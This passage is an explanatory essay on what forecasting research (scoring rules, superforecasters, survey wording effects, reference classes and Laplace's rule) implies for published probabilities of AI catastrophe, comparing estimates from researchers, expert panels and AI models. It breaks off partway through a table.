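# What Forecasting Research Implies for Estimates of AI Catastrophe Risk

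## What is being estimated and how forecasting methods are tested

A judgmental forecast rests on a person's judgment and not on a statistical model alone. Nearly every published estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a judgmental forecast, because no such catastrophe has happened and statisticians have no past cases to work from. Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured how good judgmental forecasts are and found several ways to improve them, mostly with questions about politics and economics that resolve within months or a few years. The AI estimates reach decades ahead and concern something nobody has seen, so it is unclear how much of this research applies to them.

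In public discussion the estimate is called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and the numbers vary widely. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, on the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% at a public event that Axios covered in *Amodei on AI* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contains figures from LEAP, the institute's standing panel of AI experts, and from AIRO, its dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk.

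| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | about 2036 | over 10% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | the future of AI goes "really, really badly" | none | 25% |
| LEAP experts (median) | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO, four AI models (median) | 10 September 2026 | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% |
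| AI safety leaders (median) | February 2026 | human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The two 25% figures mean different things. Amodei did not define "really, really badly" or attach a date to it. The Forecasting Research Institute has since cited the remark as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, though Amodei's words, as reported by Axios, mention neither extinction nor a time period. The safety leaders answered a question that does not mention AI. A nuclear war that ended humanity would count, and so would a future in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost control. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, adding that this would not necessarily make the future bad.

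Only the LEAP and AIRO rows come close to naming one event, and there the AI models' median is three times the experts'. Both groups also gave figures for other years. AIRO's run from 0.47% by the end of 2030 to 12.3% by 2100, and LEAP's from 0.3% to 5%, so a quotation without its deadline can be off by a factor of more than ten. (AIRO's numbers also move from week to week, since the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly rerun.)

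The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe matters even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, but a million deaths or $100 billion of damage could qualify. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that "doom" is also used loosely. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, and others the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

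Wording does not explain the whole spread, however. Extinction would kill more than 10% of people, so anyone who gives AI-caused extinction by 2036 a probability above 10% must give the LEAP event by 2050 at least as high a probability, unless the extinction is so slow that no five-year period meets LEAP's threshold. Hubinger therefore disagrees with the median LEAP expert by a factor of five or more. The safety leaders may not disagree with that expert, because a person could consistently give 25% to the safety leaders' event and LEAP's 5% to an AI catastrophe by 2100.

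### Scoring forecasts

Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that in the 1980s Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of modern forecasting research, noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. Many of their forecasts were also too vague for any event to contradict. Tetlock's remedy, in Harford's summary, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait for the result.

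Some current warnings about AI are too vague to test. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That may well be right, but nobody can score it without a number and a date. Even a number can be ambiguous. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

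Once forecasts have numbers and dates, researchers collect many of them and compare them with what happened. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events occur: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over *N* questions:

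Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose three people answer the same ten questions, and five of the events happen.

- Ann says 50% every time. Each answer misses by 0.5, so Ann scores 0.25. Ann is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything.
- Ben says 80% on five questions, of which four happen, and 20% on the other five, of which one happens. Eight answers miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Ben is as well calibrated as Ann, and the better score comes from telling likely events from unlikely ones, a skill called discrimination.
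- Cara says 100% wherever Ben says 80%, and 0% wherever Ben says 20%. Eight answers are exactly right and two are wrong by the maximum, for a score of 0.20. Cara discriminates as well as Ben but is overconfident.

The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities, a weakness that matters a great deal for forecasts of catastrophe. Its average penalty for misstating a probability is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the true one. Saying 60% about a fair coin adds a penalty of 0.01. Saying 3% about a risk that is really 1% adds only 0.0004, one twenty-fifth as much, although it overstates the danger threefold. In *Automated Oracle*, accelxr similarly complains that a forecaster who gets 1% tail risks right earns less credit than one who is marginally better at calling coin flips.

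Luck also makes it hard to judge a forecaster's skill from a handful of questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes over 1,000 hard questions to separate a good forecaster from a great one. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and has reasons to want large benchmarks, but the order of magnitude gives an idea of how much data this approach needs.

### From Tetlock's experts to the Good Judgment Project

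Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each participant saw three possible outcomes for a political or economic question, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. The study included 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, according to a talk summary from the Long Now Foundation (2007).

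Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts did worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. Among the experts, "foxes", who combine many small and sometimes conflicting pieces of information, beat "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, on both calibration and discrimination.

The public mostly remembers the comparison with a chimp throwing darts, which many experts had difficulty beating, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock was harder on the experts than they deserved. His objection has some merit, because any score depends on the choice of questions. If the set leaves out easy questions, a knowledgeable person will look closer to chance than they would across everything they know.

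Researchers next tested whether people could do better. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five university-based teams competed. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament of hundreds of questions, generally about geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers picked questions to which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. They scored forecasts with the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the errors on "yes" and "no" and so is twice as large as the version above.

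*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events from the first two years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, an account by project researchers published in Good Authority, says that the volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree and were well above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Some did very well and others did no better than guessing, and those differences were surprisingly stable over the two years.

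The project's main results were that stability and how the team used it. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) studied the effects of training people in probability, putting them in teams and tracking the best performers. Each year the project moved its top scorers into elite teams and called them superforecasters. If their scores had come from luck, they should have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this did not happen in either of two consecutive years, across hundreds of questions.

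Later evidence suggests that crowds can be well calibrated far beyond one tournament. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* summarised an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events occurred. However, the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which is worrying for estimates of AI catastrophe risk.

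### Why nobody can score the AI estimates

Some thinkers have doubted that a one-off event has a probability at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this doubt to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, and present the counterargument that every event is unique in some way. The tournaments offer some support for that counterargument. Each question was about a particular election or stretch of sea, yet the scores still separated better forecasters from worse ones, because there were hundreds of questions and all of them resolved. By contrast, whether an AI catastrophe will happen by 2100 is a single question with a deadline more than 70 years away.

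Waiting for the deadline would help less than one might expect. Take two people who give an AI catastrophe by 2100 probabilities of 0.38% and 3%. They differ by a factor of nearly eight, which could easily change what a government ought to spend on prevention. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the first person had given 99.62% to what actually happened and the second had given 97%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how far the outcome should shift an observer's trust between the two:

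0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

An observer who began with equal trust in both forecasters would end up 50.7% confident in the one who gave the lower probability. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent questions like this one, all ending without a catastrophe.

If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would be much stronger, favouring the person who said 3% by 7.9 to 1, but it would come too late to act on, and an extinction would leave nobody to evaluate the forecasts.

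Higher estimates are not much easier to check. If humanity is still here in 2036, a person who said 1% will have given that outcome only 1.1 times the probability that a person who said 10% did. Survival would be strong evidence only against estimates near 100%. Scribner lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. If that estimate came with a date and humanity survived past it, the 3% forecast would have given survival 9,700 times the probability that his did.

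The estimates can still be useful, but their accuracy has not been scored. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledges in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Karger still supports collecting them because policy debates already rest on unstated forecasts. Written probabilities let people say where they disagree and let researchers track how beliefs change, as economists have done with inflation expectations for decades.

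Researchers can score only the near-term forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put questions with short, medium and long horizons to 169 experts and superforecasters, partly to find out whether short-term accuracy correlates with particular views of the long term. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the first of those questions have now resolved. Such results bear on catastrophe risk only if we assume that people who are right about the next few years of AI are more likely to be right about its worst outcomes.

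A forecasting method therefore comes to this subject with a record from somewhere else, and the case for using it depends on whether that record transfers. Three questions help to judge this:

1. Why did the method work where researchers tested it?
2. Does the condition that made it work also hold for AI catastrophe?
3. What do forecasts about AI themselves show, including those that have already resolved?

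Choosing forecasters by their past scores worked in the Good Judgment Project because hundreds of questions resolved quickly enough to tell skill from luck. No question about an AI catastrophe has resolved "yes", and the ones that resolve "no" do little to distinguish better forecasters from worse ones. Past scores therefore can't identify good forecasters of AI catastrophe unless skill on related questions carries over.

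Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one, which gave the 5% forecast a Brier score of 0.90. A single miss like this is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Misses in the same direction year after year are harder to attribute to chance, though Alexander adds that some experts deny there is a problem.

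## How the wording and the response scale change the number

The way researchers ask for a probability affects the answer they get, and the effect can be enormous for very unlikely events. Striking evidence comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk.

### Percentages against odds

The institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and US according to Williams, some of the tournament's questions. Their median answers, given as percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this raised the question of whether the institute had learned anything by asking the experts.

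The institute then returned to the same people and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time participants filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as 1 in X, with examples | First answer divided by second |
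|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, the two AI answers imply 160 million and about 270 expected deaths. Neither seems to be a considered belief. The people who gave the first answer abandoned it when the question changed, and the second would make extinction by AI a third as likely as a given baby becoming president.

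The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which of the two moved the answers. Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some thought the format was responsible, because people mostly see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, so 0.1% feels low while one in a thousand feels high, although they are the same number. Another commenter expected a list full of tiny probabilities to have a larger effect than the format, and proposed a test. One group would see the rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and the other would see odds for common events only, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

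The institute has run about half of that test. Karger says that when the institute cut the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. The examples therefore affect at least some participants' answers. Karger is unsure how to interpret these responses, since the people who gave them may be badly calibrated or may just mean that the risk is very low. The effect of the odds format on its own is still unknown.

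People can also use percentages to express an attitude more than a quantity. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at "maybe like 15%".

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters would be affected less, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A critic agreed about the direction but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million would still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by only three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, both groups would end up near 1 in 300,000 for extinction by AI, about the lifetime risk of death by lightning.

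As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the odds format on either group. The institute did find that both groups substantially outperformed educated members of the public on 38 near-term questions, which is some indirect evidence that they are better forecasters. But someone can do well on such questions without being able to tell one in a thousand from one in a million. The format probably matters less for people who say 10% or 25%, since everyone has some experience with those probabilities. It is most likely to affect estimates around 1% and below, including the superforecasters' 0.38%.

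### Why small probabilities are hard to state and to check

Survey instructions often give respondents little help with very low probabilities. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public on a different question about AI, the instructions explain what 0%, 50% and 100% mean but describe everything between 0% and 50% only as "more likely not to occur than to occur". That description fits one chance in three as well as one in three million. A respondent who thinks a risk is 1 in 10,000 and answers in whole percentages must choose between 0%, which means no risk, and 1%, which is a hundred times their estimate.

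Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that verbal phrases and scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate and discard the beliefs of the best forecasters in particular. Jeffrey Friedman, who worked on the same study, added that precision helped most with very rare events such as mass atrocities. These findings are a good reason to let people answer in decimals, but they are weaker evidence about one-in-a-million risks, because mass atrocities, though rare, happen often enough for researchers to score the forecasts.

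AI forecasters may need the same care. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that the confidence levels language models state for their answers are mostly multiples of 5 and mostly between 80% and 100%. The newer models behind the AIRO dashboard do give figures below 1%, but a figure given to two decimal places may still be poorly calibrated.

Morris (2023), writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. The post calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because measuring the belief changes it. Any survey about extinction asks people to think about extinction, so overestimates seem the more likely error when the true risk is tiny. This does not show that the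 true risk from AI is tiny.

Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, objected that people usually err in one direction. They rarely think about one-in-100-million events, he argued, so they will say 0.001% when they mean something far smaller much more often than they will make the opposite mistake, and the few who make the opposite mistake have little effect on a median.

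Calibration data could settle such arguments, but there is almost none for very small probabilities because collecting it would take too many questions. Suppose a forecaster says "1 in 1,000" about *n* independent questions and none of the events happens. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a true rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, this chance must be below 0.05 when *p* is 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 questions. A claimed rate of 1 in 30 million would take about 90 million questions, far more than the million resolved questions and contracts in the October 2026 analysis.

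### Wording effects among AI researchers

Most people have never thought about AI extinction, which might explain why the public's answers are unstable. AI researchers have more reason to have thought about the future of their field, but their answers also shift with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The survey often gave different versions of a question to different random groups, so comparing their answers shows the effect of the wording.

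The largest effect appears in forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything. One group of 1,714 researchers was asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 were asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both definitions included the instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

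An occupation seems to be nothing more than a set of tasks, so a 69-year gap is very strange. Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for it, but they offer several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.
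- Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction.

The gap between the two dates matters for estimates of the risk of catastrophe by a given year, such as 2100. Someone who expects machines to surpass people at everything by 2047 has to count more than fifty years of risk from such machines before 2100. The later date implies that, more likely than not, these machines won't exist by 2100.

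Changing what respondents fill in also had a large effect. Half the researchers gave the probability of a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. That is a sensible default, but it means the published date of 2047 depends partly on the weights.

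The two formats gave dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined date moved 13 years earlier. That change still looks real, because even the format with the later date in 2023 gave an earlier date than the two formats combined gave in 2022. Researchers can still track how forecasts change when a format distorts them, provided they keep the format the same.

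The questions about extinction produced contradictory answers. One version asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would do so. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, yet respondents gave higher answers to the second question. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, so the same survey can produce a headline about "half of AI researchers" or "over a third".

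A precise definition does not help if respondents picture something else. In the 2022 tournament, extinction meant a world population below about 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, suspects that many forecasters were instead estimating the chance of a 99% to 99.99% loss, which would leave 80 million to 800,000 survivors. He suggested asking about several levels of loss, from a tenth of the population to nearly everyone, so that forecasters would notice how much the levels differ.

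The survey's dates are now outdated. The researchers surveyed gave AI a 50% chance of solving something like a Millennium Problem within 27 years, and AI solved one within three. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for newer surveys, Grace replied that results from a 2024 wave "should be out soon". But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 wave as the most recent large expert survey in early 2026. The wording effects have held up better than the dates, since the gap of more than sixty years between tasks and occupations also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

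### What a better format can fix

Several remedies have been proposed, but the evidence for them is thin. One is to show forecasters known risks for comparison. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of death by lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and revised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, so the error fell from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4.

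This is one person answering one question, and Karger stresses that nobody knows whether the method helps on average. It also worked because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning. For AI extinction, the list of examples gave the public new numbers to choose from, but no such knowledge of how the risk compares with the examples.

Morris describes a variant that borrows from psychophysics, the study of how people judge sensations, in which researchers name a known risk and ask only whether the forecaster's estimate is higher or lower. Pinsent suggested getting the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then narrowing it down. Like a logarithmic scale, this gives as much room to the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as to the range from 1% to 10%. Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to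 extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics has implied that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider.

The institute has started to test such ideas on questions with known answers. Karger reported in 2024 that some formats were proving more accurate than others for low probabilities in an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. The language-model experiments reviewed in *Hearsay or Fact?* are a reason for caution. Asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one, improved its calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third.

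Asking each person in several formats also shows how firm a belief is, but it does not resolve conflicts between the answers. If someone gives both of the public's median answers on AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, the ordinary average is 1%, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 39,000. Neither is obviously what the person believes, and the person may have no stable belief.

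A good format can therefore reduce the errors people make when they turn a belief into a number, such as rounding to whole percentages, confusing a thousandth with a millionth, or giving a part a higher probability than the whole. Clear definitions can reduce misreadings of the question, though some researchers may have read "feasible" as "adopted", which suggests that some people will always misread it. No format can correct a mistaken belief about AI. Karger hopes to approach that problem gradually, by moving from the chance that lightning kills someone this year to the chance that it kills a random person in 50 years, when technology may have changed the risk. The second question is harder, but forecasters can still start from a base rate.

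## Analogies and base rates

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an event happened. A forecaster who starts from it takes what psychologists call the outside view. Someone who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the obstacles.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, which comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. A member who knew many such projects then tried to recall how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

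Kahneman has since warned against making too much of this story. In *McKinsey Quarterly*, he calls the accuracy of the outside-view forecast "surely a fluke" and claims only that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes that the inside view isn't even close. People seldom look for such cases unprompted. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

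### Reference classes for railways and roads

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar finished projects (the reference class), works out the distribution of their results and estimates where the new project falls in it. The class must include enough projects for meaningful statistics, but they must be similar enough to the new one for a fair comparison.

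Transport projects exceeded their cost forecasts by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, with no improvement in 70 years. For the UK Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compiled a reference class of 172 road projects, 80% of which had overrun by 32% or less. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five chance of overspending on a new road should therefore add 32% to the estimate. The figure for rail was 57%. When consultants applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, the promoter's estimate of £320 million, which already included an allowance for optimism, rose to £400 million. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the other places that have used the method.

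Reference class forecasting works for railways because there are many finished projects of the same kind and because planners err in a known direction, some from optimism and others because they understate costs on purpose to win funding. AI catastrophe has no past cases, and nobody knows whether today's estimates are too high or too low, so there is no obvious direction in which to correct them. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond historical precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

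### Structured analogies

When there are too few cases to form a distribution, forecasters can still use a handful of analogies, but they tend to do it badly. Green and Armstrong (2004) suspect in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* that people stop looking once they find one analogy that supports their forecast. In their example, US officials approved an oil refinery in Maine based on a comparison of the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

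Green and Armstrong's remedy has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes if feasible.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10 and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes.
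5. The administrator derives a forecast with a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

In the last step, the experts do not make the forecast themselves, because Green and Armstrong think experts have useful knowledge but combine it unreliably.

They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and discarded answers from anyone who recognised one. Experts recruited by email chose among three to six outcomes for each conflict. The percentages below are averages across the eight conflicts.

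| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Expert gave one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert gave two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Experts using structured analogies were more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where 73% of unaided forecasts were right, compared with 57% of those using structured analogies. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, 25% of their forecasts were right, compared with 45% for the mechanical rule. Discussing the problem with colleagues made no difference to accuracy, and experts with five or more years in conflict management were slightly less accurate than the others.

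These results are encouraging, but they come from only eight conflicts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who thought of two or more analogies may have been more accurate simply because they knew more. The rule used only the closest analogy unless there was a tie, and when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all the analogies, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. The experiment therefore supports searching widely for a close match, but not averaging all the analogies found.

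### Rival classes for an AI catastrophe

Some of this procedure is easy to apply to AI, since an administrator could describe an AI catastrophe and ask experts for analogies. But nobody has direct experience of a technology killing a tenth of humanity, and experts disagree sharply about which cases are similar.

One candidate reference class is major technologies and economic upheavals. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) defends this choice, arguing that transitions from writing to the internet were disruptive but "ultimately became governable". The paper names the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons as the closest parallels. The Industrial Revolution suggests upheaval with a good chance of greater wealth at the end, while nuclear weapons suggest a danger that people have to keep managing, as they have for about 80 years. The paper therefore recommends strong safeguards against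 the worst outcomes.

Another possible reference class is past predictions of disaster. *On AI Doom* says that if every generation had expected armageddon and had good arguments for it, it would be rational to discount the current fear too, but it questions whether earlier generations really had such fears. The most systematic attempt to count comparable warnings is *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011), an unpublished study by Green and Armstrong. They collected 71 proposed analogies to the alarm over global warming and kept 26. Each concerned a human catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment, had the backing of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. Green and Armstrong judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. By their count, governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in 20. They predicted that the alarm over global warming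 would turn out the same way.

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) checked the two cases he knew well. He found that Green and Armstrong had coded the warning about radon gas in homes as wrong in direction, as if radon saved lives, although researchers believe it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. He also objected that radon and power lines were limited dangers, unlike global warming. Commenters on the post noticed that the list left out vaccinations and that none of the 26 forecasts had been coded "accurate". Another commenter, John Mashey, complained that Green and Armstrong were letting a forecasting method override the physics of the greenhouse effect.

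Mashey's complaint matters most for AI. A count of old warnings doesn't show whether a new one is well argued, so it can justify initial scepticism but can't replace examining the arguments. The 26 cases are also a poor match for a warning about AI takeover, which would fail the study's own criteria because it doesn't concern pollution or any other effect on the physical environment. Relaxing those criteria would let in warnings about wars, pandemics and financial crashes, some of which came true.

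People who expect AI to be very dangerous often prefer a third class, species that met a more capable one. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, includes it partly because it is a common analogy in arguments about superhuman AI, and because most of those arguments concern intelligence in general and so should apply to intelligent animals too. One version uses measures of how much of the world humans came to control, such as the share of land people use and the decline of wildlife. Its estimates range from less than one in ten billion to 50%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.014%. Even within this class, the choice of average can change the answer by a factor of more than 400.

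A made-up example shows how much the ratings matter. Suppose an expert rates the Industrial Revolution 7 out of 10 for similarity to AI, nuclear weapons 6, past alarms 4 and displaced species 3, and only the last counts as a catastrophe. Green and Armstrong's rule gives the answer "no catastrophe", which doesn't help someone decide whether the chance is 1% or 10%. Weighting the outcomes by similarity gives a probability of 3/20, or 15%. A colleague who swaps the ratings for the Industrial Revolution and displaced species gets 35%. If the first expert then remembers eight other harmless technologies and rates each of them 5, the 15% falls to 3/60, or 5%. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of seven, though neither expert has learned anything new about AI.

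### Laplace's rule and the definition of a trial

An obvious problem with base rates for a first-time event is that the count of past cases is zero, and zero is not a sensible forecast. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Its estimate is the share of successes after adding one extra success and one extra failure to the record. For an event that has not happened in *n* trials, it gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the event will happen in the next trial.

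For a forecast over the next *m* trials, multiply the chances that each one passes without the event:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance that the event happens at least once is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). The table applies this formula to an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050, with 2026 counted as a completed year. The numbers of models and technologies are illustrative assumptions.

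| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Trials to come | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since AI research began in 1956 | 70 | 24 | 25% |
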